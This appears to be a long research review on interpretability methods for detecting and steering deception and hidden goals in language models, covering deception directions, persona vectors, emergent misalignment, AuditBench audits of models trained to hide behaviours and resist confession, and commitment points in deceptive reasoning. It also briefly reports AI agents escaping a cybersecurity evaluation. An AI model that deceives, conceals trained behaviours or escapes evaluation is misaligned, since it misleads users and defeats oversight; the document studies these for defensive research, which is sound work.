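Most deception directions come from models that were told to deceive. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Josiah Luikham used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to test whether these directions also apply when a model deceives without being told to. The instructed prompts gave the model a fact and told it to be honest, to fabricate or to omit. The spontaneous prompts gave it a fact and a reason to hide the fact. In one, the model had compiled a factory's safety logs and knew that a faulty guard had led to an injury, but reporting this would bring heavy fines. A user then asked whether a guard failure had injured anyone.

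Luikham computed a direction for each setting from the tokens of the model's responses and used the cosine between the directions to measure how closely they align. The cosine was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, both far above chance. Two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d* in size, which is about 0.011 for the model's residual stream of 8,192 dimensions.

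The two fabrication directions have a cosine of 0.519, which still leaves most of each direction unshared. The part of one that lies along the other accounts for about 27% of its squared length (0.519² ≈ 0.27). For the omission directions, the share is about 19%.

Steering had strong effects. Luikham added or subtracted directions at layers 19 to 32, and another language model rated the responses from 0 to 100 for fabrication and omission. The table gives average scores on the spontaneous prompts for directions taken from the last token of the prompt.

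| Direction | Fabrication, subtracting | Fabrication, adding | Omission, subtracting | Omission, adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 6.2 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| From instructed deception | 1.3 | 84.8 | 17.4 | 75.5 |
| From spontaneous deception | 3.6 | 45.9 | 14.0 | 87.8 |
| Six random directions (range) | 4.1–10.5 | 3.9–7.3 | 44.7–59.9 | 37.1–51.7 |

The model rarely fabricated without steering, so Luikham also looked separately at the scenarios where it had. Subtracting the instructed direction made 96.55% of these responses honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86.2% honest. Random directions made 35% honest on average, so the result would have been misleading without this control. The sample was also small, since the percentages fit 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios.

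Directions taken from the last token of the prompt generally steered the model better than directions from the response tokens, even though deception was easier to detect on the response tokens. A probe for spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.934 on response tokens but only 0.530 at the last prompt token, where 0.5 is guessing. Subtracting the spontaneous-deception direction found on response tokens was meant to reduce fabrication, but it raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 20.4.

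One possible explanation is that a probe has to classify single cases, while a steering direction is computed from averages over many. Two groups can differ consistently on average even when individual cases overlap too much to classify. Lee and colleagues' brain decoder likewise did much better on a person's averaged scans than on single choices. Timing may also matter, because the last prompt token comes before the answer. A direction taken there may affect what the model does next, while response tokens may mostly carry the content and wording of a lie it has already begun.

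The two settings' directions from the last prompt token were also nearly perpendicular. At layer 35, just above the steered layers, their cosine similarity was 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. Both directions still suppressed deception, which is possible if a behaviour depends on several activations at once. Suppose a model lies whenever two activations add up to more than 3, and both are currently 2. Subtracting 2 from either one lowers the sum to 2 and stops the lie, even though the two changes are perpendicular. A direction that suppresses deception may therefore be only one of many that do.

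These results come from one author testing one model in artificial scenarios. In judging whether responses were deceptive, the model that rated them agreed with a human in 85% of fabrication cases and 82% of omission cases. Such rating errors are too small to explain the gap between the steering directions and the random ones, but the same token positions may not be best in another model.

### Detectors that do not work as controls

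Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar mismatch for a different kind of dishonesty. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two perfectly (an AUROC of 1), but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Adding the difference between the average activations for invented and real things led the model to make up even more answers.

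Galeone and colleagues also built directions from words. Each possible next word has a direction in the residual stream that raises its score. For detection, they subtracted the average direction for confident openings, such as "The" and "Paris", from the average for cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". For control, they did the same with words that begin refusals and words that begin compliant answers. The cosine between the detection and control directions was 0.12, and in three other models it was between 0.12 and 0.20. They treat this consistency as a stable sign that detection and control are separate.

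But the consistency may just come from the word lists. The detection direction uses ten words with weights of ±1/5, and the control direction uses eight words with weights of ±1/4. Three words are in both lists, "I" and "The" with matching signs and "It" with opposite signs. If the directions for different words were perpendicular and equally long, the dot product of the two combined directions would be (1 + 1 − 1)/20 = 0.05. Their lengths would be √0.4 and √0.5, so their cosine would be 0.05/√0.2, or about 0.11. That is almost the measured value, and it would be the same for any model.

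The behavioural results are better evidence. Steering with the detection direction built from words reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Galeone and colleagues then turned this direction 15 degrees towards the control direction and tried it on harder questions. The model's rate of admitting that it could not answer rose from 13% to 60% on questions about plausible inventions, such as a fictitious treaty. It wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real things. By contrast, a single direction both detected and completely stopped the model's habit of wrapping data in formatting marks, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

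Other attempts to steer deception have had mixed success. *Rift* (2026) describes a direction in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that separated lies from honest answers well (AUROC 0.93). Adding the direction did not produce coherent lies, and subtracting it did not restore the truth in any of eight attempts. *Identifying “Deception Vectors” In Models*, a post about models that reason before answering, reports 89% for detecting deception and 40% for inducing it. Luikham's much larger effects may come from the bigger model, the choice of token or the scenarios, but these experiments cannot separate these possibilities.

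Finding one direction that changes a behavior doesn't rule out others. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models, but in 2025 Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found that several dimensions were involved. These findings are compatible, because the earlier experiments showed only that one direction was enough to have a large effect. Refusal still appears to be low-dimensional, since it involves only a few directions in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions.

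### Persona vectors

Researchers have applied the same subtraction to broader character traits. A persona vector is a direction for a trait such as kindness or malice. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues computed these vectors from the difference in a model's activations under system prompts for opposite traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the process can start from only a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can then use the vector to monitor or change the trait.

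In favourable tests, the model expresses a trait more strongly as the vector's coefficient increases. *PERSONA* (2026) found a steady rise using ten vectors, one for each end of five standard personality dimensions. Vectors for opposite traits pointed in strongly opposed directions. Some traits, such as dependability, had little room to rise because the model already showed them strongly.

Steering is less reliable in other settings. The directions in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) detected personality traits well, but the effect of steering with them depended strongly on context, and explicitly describing a personality in the prompt consistently overrode it. A trait like "agreeable" also covers many different behaviours, so its direction is an average that may not fit any of them well.

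Trait directions overlap too. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding 2 units of one also raises the reading of the other by 1. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found such overlaps, for example between agreeableness and openness. Making all the directions perpendicular removed the overlap but made steering much less effective. This suggests that the shared part contributed to the steering effect, so an overseer who steered a model towards honesty might also change other traits.

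*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) proposes using persona vectors to see which traits training has encouraged, rather than as controls for adjusting each trait. Some traits were already a model's default, some responded to steering, and others resisted the standard method. When the researchers combined two traits, the traits interfered with each other only if steering could change both.

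### When narrow training changes general conduct

Training can also change a model's character by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Anna Soligo and colleagues then compared models trained on these datasets and reported that the directions for misaligned behaviour were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. If this held generally, overseers could detect many kinds of bad conduct by monitoring a single direction.

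In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) also looked for shared components. They trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on the medical, financial and sports data and found a misalignment direction in each. They copied attention heads one at a time from the trained model into the original and measured how far each head moved the activations along that direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three models.

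To test whether the top heads mattered, they replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the same heads in the original model. The table shows the share of answers that another language model judged both coherent and misaligned.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
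| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent. Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the three shared heads' outputs from one trained model to another, which reproduced 59% to 119% of the original heads' effect on which answers the model preferred. This is fairly good evidence that broad misconduct can depend on a small set of components, although the final test used only nine prompts and much misalignment remained, especially in the medical model. All three models had learned from bad advice, so the heads may be involved in giving bad advice rather than misalignment generally.

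*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested more varied training data. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, in line with the earlier finding, but the cosine between the directions from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Format also mattered, since in a Qwen model of the same size, the direction from medical advice had a cosine of only 0.46 with the direction from similar material rewritten as code.

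They also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing a direction taken from the model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.28%. An overseer who tried to repair one misaligned model with a direction from another could therefore make the problem worse.

Li and colleagues argue that misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations were from the average for the training data. Closer prompts tended to produce worse answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this from the averages of groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, so distance would predict a single answer less well. When they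 prompted the original models to act evil, the relation with distance varied widely between models and averaged close to zero. They conclude that narrow training does not simply switch a model to an evil persona.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations before narrow training could be used to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. The basis for this misalignment may therefore already be present in the original model, with training determining how much of it appears and where.

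The size of the effect is uncertain, though. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. The same experiments gave only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The measure is also too broad to show much about deception. Li's judge gave each answer a single score for being "harmful, deceptive, evil, or misaligned", so a model's score could improve if it gave less dangerous advice but deceived people just as often.

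## Whether goals and deceptive plans are separate parts

Some researchers hope for more control over a model than steering gives. If a capable model stored its goal in one place, an overseer could read the goal and replace it if it was bad.

### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) gave the best-known version of this hope, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He imagined a model containing a general-purpose search process that takes in a goal and returns a plan for achieving it, much as a route planner finds a route to whatever destination someone enters. He proposed that overseers find the model's internal concept for something people want it to pursue, such as what the user intends, then find the search process and rewire it so that this concept becomes its goal.

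The proposal assumes that the model has a suitable concept. Wentworth expects it to, because he thinks the world makes some concepts useful to any mind. *The Plan* (2025), his latest yearly update, gives the example of gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that soon only their total energy, their number and the size of the box help predict anything about the gas. A human, an alien and an AI that studied the gas should therefore all arrive at those three quantities. It is much less clear that "what the user intends" is such a concept.

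The proposal also assumes that training produces a search process that can accept different goals. Wentworth argues that hard problems break down into easier ones. For example, someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for a route to Sacramento. A single process that accepts any destination can solve all these smaller problems, and it takes up less of a network than a separate process for each, so training should favour it. The overseer would replace only the outermost goal and leave the process free to set its own subgoals.

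Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that training also favours efficiency, and that rules of thumb take much less computation than search. A model might compare ten plans and choose the best, but most of the work would be in coming up with those ten. An overseer who changed only the final comparison would be choosing among plans made for the old goal. Another commenter pointed out that a chess engine relies on specialised knowledge about winning. If its goal changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, its tables of won and lost endgames would be useless.

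Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps in finding a route between any two points. Shah accepted that a system built this way could plausibly be retargeted, but expected real systems to be more closely tuned to the tasks they were trained on. This disagreement is about what training produces, so making progress on it requires looking inside trained networks.

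### A maze network with a movable target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for goals in a network with 3.5 million parameters that solves mazes. During training, the network earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

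Mini and colleagues studied a maze-solving network in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would do so. The network was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps needed to get there. The network therefore had at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

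About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, that correspond to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the researchers saw activity that followed the position of the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

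They then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a chosen spot in one channel. The network often went to that spot instead of the real cheese. This is the best small-scale support for Wentworth's hope, because the researchers could read where the network was heading and redirect it by editing one number.

The edits gave only partial control over where the network went. Some squares were hard to target, especially those far from the usual path to the top right corner. The average probability per step of moving straight towards the chosen square was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 for every step, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 2.6% of the time (0.695¹⁰), although it might still arrive by a less direct route. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts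 of the network must also track the cheese.

Steering also worked only one way for each goal. The researchers computed a direction by subtracting the activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this direction made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar direction for the top-right corner drew the network there, but subtracting it did not keep it away.

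A more basic limitation is that the 11 channels represent where the cheese is, not how the network uses that information. Changing them can send the network somewhere else without changing its goal. Similarly, subtracting the cheese direction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Mini and colleagues did not locate whatever makes the network go to the cheese in one maze and the corner in another, which is the part an overseer would most want to change. Their experiments also did not show that the network plans its route by searching.

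### A mouse's choice across the whole brain

The closest evidence from brains comes from mice making a simple decision. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, reported recordings that 12 laboratories made as the International Brain Laboratory. An image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse got water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one.

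The image was sometimes faint or absent. For dozens of trials at a time, one side was four times as likely as the other to be correct, so a mouse could guess from recent experience. The mice chose correctly on 81.4% of all trials and on 58.7% of trials with no image.

The laboratories inserted 699 probes into the brains of 139 mice and recorded from 279 areas. They isolated 75,708 individual neurons, and their main analyses covered 201 regions. They tried to predict from each region's activity which side the image was on and which way the mouse was about to turn the wheel.

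Information about the image appeared first in known visual regions, after about 34 milliseconds in part of the thalamus and 42 in the primary visual cortex. It reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 milliseconds or more. Once the researchers held the mouse's choice and other factors constant, only 0.5% of neurons responded to which side the image was on. The researchers could read the mouse's upcoming choice from more regions than they could read the image from, including parts of the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Activity related to movement and reward appeared almost everywhere.

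A signal can be widespread without being needed everywhere. Many of the mouse's brain regions may have received the signal of a choice made elsewhere, so finding it in a region doesn't show that the choice was made there. Meshulam and colleagues note that silencing regions that seemed to be involved in decisions has sometimes had little effect on behaviour. Those regions may only have received the signal, or other regions may have been able to take over.

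Some of the signals may not reflect the choice. The mice chose correctly about four times in five, so a region that encoded only which side the image was on would predict the choice about as often. The single-neuron analysis controls for this overlap, but the whole-region decoding does not.

The map also can't show where a mouse's brain represents its goal, because the mouse had the same goal, getting water, on every trial. To find a goal by decoding, researchers would need to compare trials with the goal and trials without it. A language model with one persistent objective poses the same problem, because it would have that objective in every conversation an overseer could record.

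### Recognising a hidden behaviour without locating it

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by training a known behaviour into a model and then testing whether an auditor can find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, opposition to AI regulation or flattery. Some models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess.

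An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows how often the investigator succeeded with some of the tools.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and generated user messages | 53.2% |
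| Chat and prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not look inside the audited model. In each, a helper model writes a wide range of prompts. In text completion, the audited model continues ordinary text outside the chat format. In generated user messages, which Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, it writes what the user might say next. In prefilled answers, it continues a reply whose opening words the helper has chosen. Without the helper, these tools were no better than ordinary chat.

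Tools that use activations helped mainly with the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools sometimes produced a good clue that the investigator ignored or could not distinguish from noise.

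Even the successful audits identified a behaviour without locating it in the model. The investigator only had to describe the behaviour in words, and the tools read activations from a layer the researchers had chosen beforehand. If a model's activations repeatedly relate to one country, an auditor might correctly guess that the model has a secret loyalty without learning which components produce it.

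The investigator may sometimes have found a description of the behaviour instead of its cause. Text completion, which asks a model to continue a document, succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the document-trained models with weaker training against confession. These models had learned from thousands of documents describing their behaviour, so text completion is a good way to retrieve those descriptions.

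AuditBench's models may also be a poor test of methods that do try to locate goals. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the behaviours with a training method that limits the change to each weight matrix to affecting at most 64 directions in its output. The behaviours may therefore be more compact than goals learned in ordinary training. Some of them, such as flattery, are closer to habits than to goals.

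### Deception without a dedicated part

A system can deceive by combining knowledge of the facts, a model of the listener and an incentive, each of which also has honest uses. Perhaps auditors should therefore not expect to find a separate part for deception.

Suppose a program sells a used car with a faulty gearbox and chooses whichever reply has the highest expected profit. A sale earns $1,000, and a false statement costs an average of $200 in later complaints. The program estimates that a buyer will buy with probability 0.2 after hearing "The gearbox is faulty" and 0.7 after hearing "The gearbox is fine." The expected profit is 0.2 × $1,000 = $200 for the honest reply and 0.7 × $1,000 − $200 = $500 for the lie, so the program lies.

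Now suppose the buyer has a mechanic's report on the gearbox, so a lie would reduce the chance of a sale to 0.1. The lie is then worth 0.1 × 1,000 − 200 = −$100, and the program tells the truth. The program's deception is strategic because its reply depends on what the buyer knows and what the program stands to gain. But the same calculation produces its honest replies. Removing the part that predicts the buyer's reaction would stop the program from choosing lies strategically, but also from judging which true facts might interest a buyer.

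*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025) describes the general difficulty that deception is defined in terms of beliefs and intentions, while interpretability describes computations. In the most convenient case, one variable in the computation corresponds to the intention, as the refusal direction seems to correspond to a decision to refuse. But an intention might consist of several simpler states, exist in several redundant versions, or emerge from the process as a whole. For example, a chess program that searches ahead can be said to know that one move is better than another, but this knowledge comes from running the search and isn't contained in any single part of the program.

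The post suggests looking separately for the ingredients of strategic deception, including a model's representations of the world, itself and the user. This is practical because models often infer users' beliefs during ordinary conversation, while examples of scheming are rare and dangerous to wait for. But a detector for one ingredient would raise many false alarms. In the car example, the prediction of the buyer's reaction is just as active when the program decides to be honest.

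The used-car program proves that deception doesn't require a dedicated part, but a language model might still have one. Merrill and Srivastava found attention heads that affected deception in several situations, which is some evidence that deception relies on some of the same parts across situations. However, those heads may also be involved in honest decisions.

### Four mistaken inferences

The coin-tossing machine that Shkolnikov describes is even simpler than the used-car program. It makes no predictions about anyone, but an observer who saw only the quarter of cases in which it trades on inside information and denies it might look for a deceptive mechanism that doesn't exist. Shkolnikov names four such mistakes:

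- *Deferred commitment* means treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had already made the choice.
- *Selection misattribution* means treating an answer as the model's preference when random sampling picked an answer that the model had ranked lower.
- *Utility misattribution* means treating a preference for a false answer as deceit without showing that the benefit of misleading someone contributed to it.
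- *Emergence misattribution* means concluding that a model invented a deceptive strategy when the strategy may have come from its prompt or training data.

Shkolnikov demonstrated the problem with sampling by giving two models a factual record and a yes-or-no question about it. When the sampling rule allowed a false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false. Some of these false answers came from a model that had scored the true answer higher. An overseer could not explain such an answer by searching the model for an intention, because a random number generator produced the falsehood.

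Another experiment compared giving a model a reason to deceive with also giving it a plan. One prompt told a model in the role of a trading system to preserve its gains, and explained that it would lose them if it disclosed its inside source. A second prompt added a plan to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the plan raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The results from these two models weaken the case that models readily form a deceptive plan from a goal and an incentive, although more capable models might need less help.

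Goals can also come from outside the model. Shkolnikov discusses the AI agents that escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The task prompt gave them an objective, and the software around them kept calling the model, returning results and storing information until it met a stopping condition. In a system like this, the stated goal is easy to find and replace because it is in the prompt. But the prompt does not determine every subgoal an agent adopts, and it may not reveal a goal that came from training.

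### The sentence at which a model commits

A deceptive plan might form at a clear point in a model's reasoning even if it isn't located in particular components. To look for that point, Merrill and Srivastava generated 50 continuations after each of several selected sentences in the reasoning and measured the share that were deceptive. If 10 continuations are deceptive after sentence 11 and 40 are after sentence 12, the share jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, and they call sentence 12 a commitment juncture. Testing every sentence would take a lot of compute, so they first searched for the point where the share passes 0.5 and then tested more sentences around the largest jump.

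They counted only jumps of more than 0.3. Each rate is based on 50 continuations, so the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most √(2 × 0.25/50), or 0.1. A jump of 0.3 is therefore at least three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. People who read the reasoning could usually see the change as well. Most readers expected the model to deceive in 26.1% of the extracts that stopped just before the juncture, and in 78.7% of those that included it.

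Many deceptive responses had no such moment. A juncture occurred in 58.2% of one model's deceptive responses, but in 16.0% to 40.6% of those from the other three models. In the responses without a juncture, deception may have become likely more gradually or been likely from the beginning.

Merrill and Srivastava checked whether junctures have anything in common by training classifiers on four of their five situations and testing them on the fifth. Classifiers that used only the words of the reasoning did about as well as guessing, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.54. Those that used activations from the last layer scored 0.65 to 0.71. Those that used measures of attention, such as how far the model's attention shifted between the current sentence and earlier text, scored 0.64 to 0.73. Combining attention with activations gave 0.70 to 0.76.

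Some signal inside the models therefore carried over from card games to car sales, although the vocabulary did not. But the signal is weak, since even the best of these classifiers would rank about a quarter of pairs in the wrong order. A shift in attention might also show only that the model is settling on an answer, whether honest or deceptive, because similar classifiers could predict about as accurately the sentences at which a model became committed to honesty.

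The researchers kept a starting point only if the model was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive from there. A model already set on deceiving someone would deceive every time, so its responses would never enter the data. The junctures therefore show when an undecided model settles on deception, and carrying out an existing plan may work quite differently.

Once a model has written a sentence that commits it to a course of action, the commitment is partly in the text, which the model processes again for every later word. Shkolnikov found the same with arbitrary choices. Once a sampled choice was part of the conversation, the model's later preference matched it about 99% of the time. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that an overseer could detect a committing sentence as it appears, revise it and let the model continue. This could work even if no component is dedicated to deception, but only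 if the model writes down the step that commits it.

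## Why some functions gather in one place, and training models so that they do

Today's models may have no part dedicated to deception, but that could depend on how developers build and train them. The study of brains suggests some reasons why certain functions gather in one place. Developers can also try to make a behaviour gather in one place, so that they know where it is and can remove it.

### Wiring, development and practice

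Neurons send signals along fibres, and longer fibres take up more space and use more energy. This favours placing neurons close together if they exchange many signals. Suppose four neurons sit in a row, and A1 needs a connection to A2, and B1 to B2. Each connection spans two steps if the order is A1, B1, A2, B2, but only one if the order is A1, A2, B1, B2.

Which functions get their own brain region depends on development and practice as well as the need to keep wiring short. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a reading area. Yet people who learn to read develop a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words, in roughly the same place from person to person. Its position probably depends on connections that exist before they learn to read. Literate people also read constantly, and reading differs from most other uses of vision,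 so neurons dedicated to it are rarely idle and don't have to serve conflicting purposes.

Language is the best example of a complex ability with its own brain regions. Researchers find the human language network by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words. According to *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute et al., 2025), this network lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes and responds little to music or arithmetic. People with damage confined to these areas have serious difficulty with language, but largely keep their ability to calculate, reason and work out what others think.

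The brain's language network responds to grammar and word meaning, in both speech and writing, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* They note that some researchers think the evidence relies too heavily on brain scans, and that others question whether the form of language can be separated from its use.

Nothing in an ordinary transformer favours short connections between neurons. Every neuron in a layer can take input from the whole residual stream, and shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, would not change the output. A function can therefore be localized only in the sense that it uses few components, which need not be near each other. Transformers also have no equivalent of brain development, in which regions mature at different times and start with different connections.

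The remaining pressure toward localization is frequent use of a distinctive computation. A model uses grammar to predict almost every word, but it presumably deceives much less often. If frequent use localizes functions in transformers, language should be among the first functions to get its own components and deception among the last.

### Language units in ordinary models

AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a language network in 18 models using a test from neuroscience. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and measured every entry of the residual stream after every layer. They counted each entry at each layer as a unit, and picked the 1% of units whose activations were most reliably higher for sentences. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 units, so 1% is about 1,300.

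They removed the selected units in ten of the models. Mistral 7B then continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", but it still gave the usual ending when they removed the same number of random units. Removing just 0.125% of units clearly lowered scores on language tests, while removing as many random ones had little effect. The selected units also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic or computer code, much as the brain's language network does.

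The method was less successful for other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Removing these units should have lowered scores most on the hardest mathematics questions, but it clearly did so in only three of ten models. For social inference, the ability closest to what a deceiver needs, they compared stories about people with false beliefs to stories about outdated photographs or maps, and found specialised units in only four of ten models. All the models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones might specialise more.

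Hanna and colleagues doubt that even the language result shows a language network. A few units in each layer have activations up to 20 times larger than the others, and setting these to zero can ruin a model whatever they represent. A random 1% of units would contain few of them, so the random control would not reveal the problem. Their suggestion that the selection method favours such units because their activations are large is less convincing. AlKhamissi's team ranked units by a t-value, which divides the difference between two averages by its uncertainty and so stays the same if all of a unit's activations are multiplied by 20. A better control would remove other units with equally large activations.

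Another problem is that every task a language model does involves language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand any question, including one about reasoning. The main evidence that human language areas are specific to language is that people with damage to them can still solve problems presented without words, and there is no comparable evidence for the models.

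*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used six models to predict the brain activity of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Zeroing 1% of the weights that mattered across languages cut prediction accuracy by 60%, but it also broke the models. One model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 6.75 to almost 3.8 million. Zeroing weights that mattered mainly for one language did more selective damage. The models still worked, and predictions worsened mostly for native speakers of that language. A model can therefore have both a shared core and smaller specialised sets of weights.

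### Whether grammar and reasoning separate

Hanna and colleagues distinguished formal tasks, which require correct grammar and word forms, from functional tasks, which require facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation. A formal task might be to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", and a functional one might be to name the capital of France. For each of ten tasks in five models, they looked for the smallest set of connections (a circuit) that could achieve at least 85% of the model's performance while the rest of the model processed a misleading input, rather than having its units zeroed.

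The circuits for formal tasks shared few connections, though they should have shared many if models had a language network like the brain's. For a typical pair of formal tasks, only 15% of the connections in either circuit were in both, compared with 11% for a formal and a functional task. Every circuit included the blocks of neurons in every layer, so there was no sign of a compact language area.

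The researchers also tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. On a scale where 1 is the full model's performance, formal circuits typically scored 0.11 on other formal tasks, and functional circuits scored 0.14 on other functional tasks. When circuits from one group were tested on tasks from the other, the typical scores were 0.01 and 0.05. This measure gives more weight to important connections, so the two kinds of task may rely on somewhat different mechanisms even though neither has a region of its own. But even 0.11 is very low, so most of each mechanism seems to be particular to its task. The comparison left out social reasoning because models were generally poor at it.

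### Limiting the number of connections

Since ordinary training doesn't reliably produce separate parts, developers could add a pressure similar to wiring cost. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this by limiting the number of connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

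The researchers trained these models on computer code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head carried this information to the end of the text. The whole circuit had nine connections. It still worked when the researchers held the rest of the model at its average values, and removing it severely damaged performance.

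Limiting how many neurons are active at once, instead of how many connections they have, can also make them specialise. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) trained a small model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. Descriptions of its neurons predicted with 87% accuracy when they would be active, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

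Gao and colleagues report that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. They could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same limit. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They suggest training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one on a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception. So far they have tried coupling a sparse model to an ordinary one on two simple coding tasks. A sparse model could still produce deception by combining general abilities, but the way it combined them would be easier to follow.

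### Dividing a model into modules

Another approach is to build a model from separate modules, as the brain has separate networks. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) proposes specialist modules for vision, language and sound, with a controller that decides which to use. This design would make it easier to see which module handled an input, but deception can occur within language alone, so these modules may not isolate it.

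Dividing a network into parts doesn't ensure that the parts match functions people care about. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the "expert" blocks of neurons in many current models do not reliably specialise by subject. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which Golechha and others trained a model to form clusters of neurons that interact little with each other. This produced smaller circuits, but the clusters were no more specialised for particular tasks. Developers probably have to label examples of a function to put it in a chosen place.

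### Gradient routing

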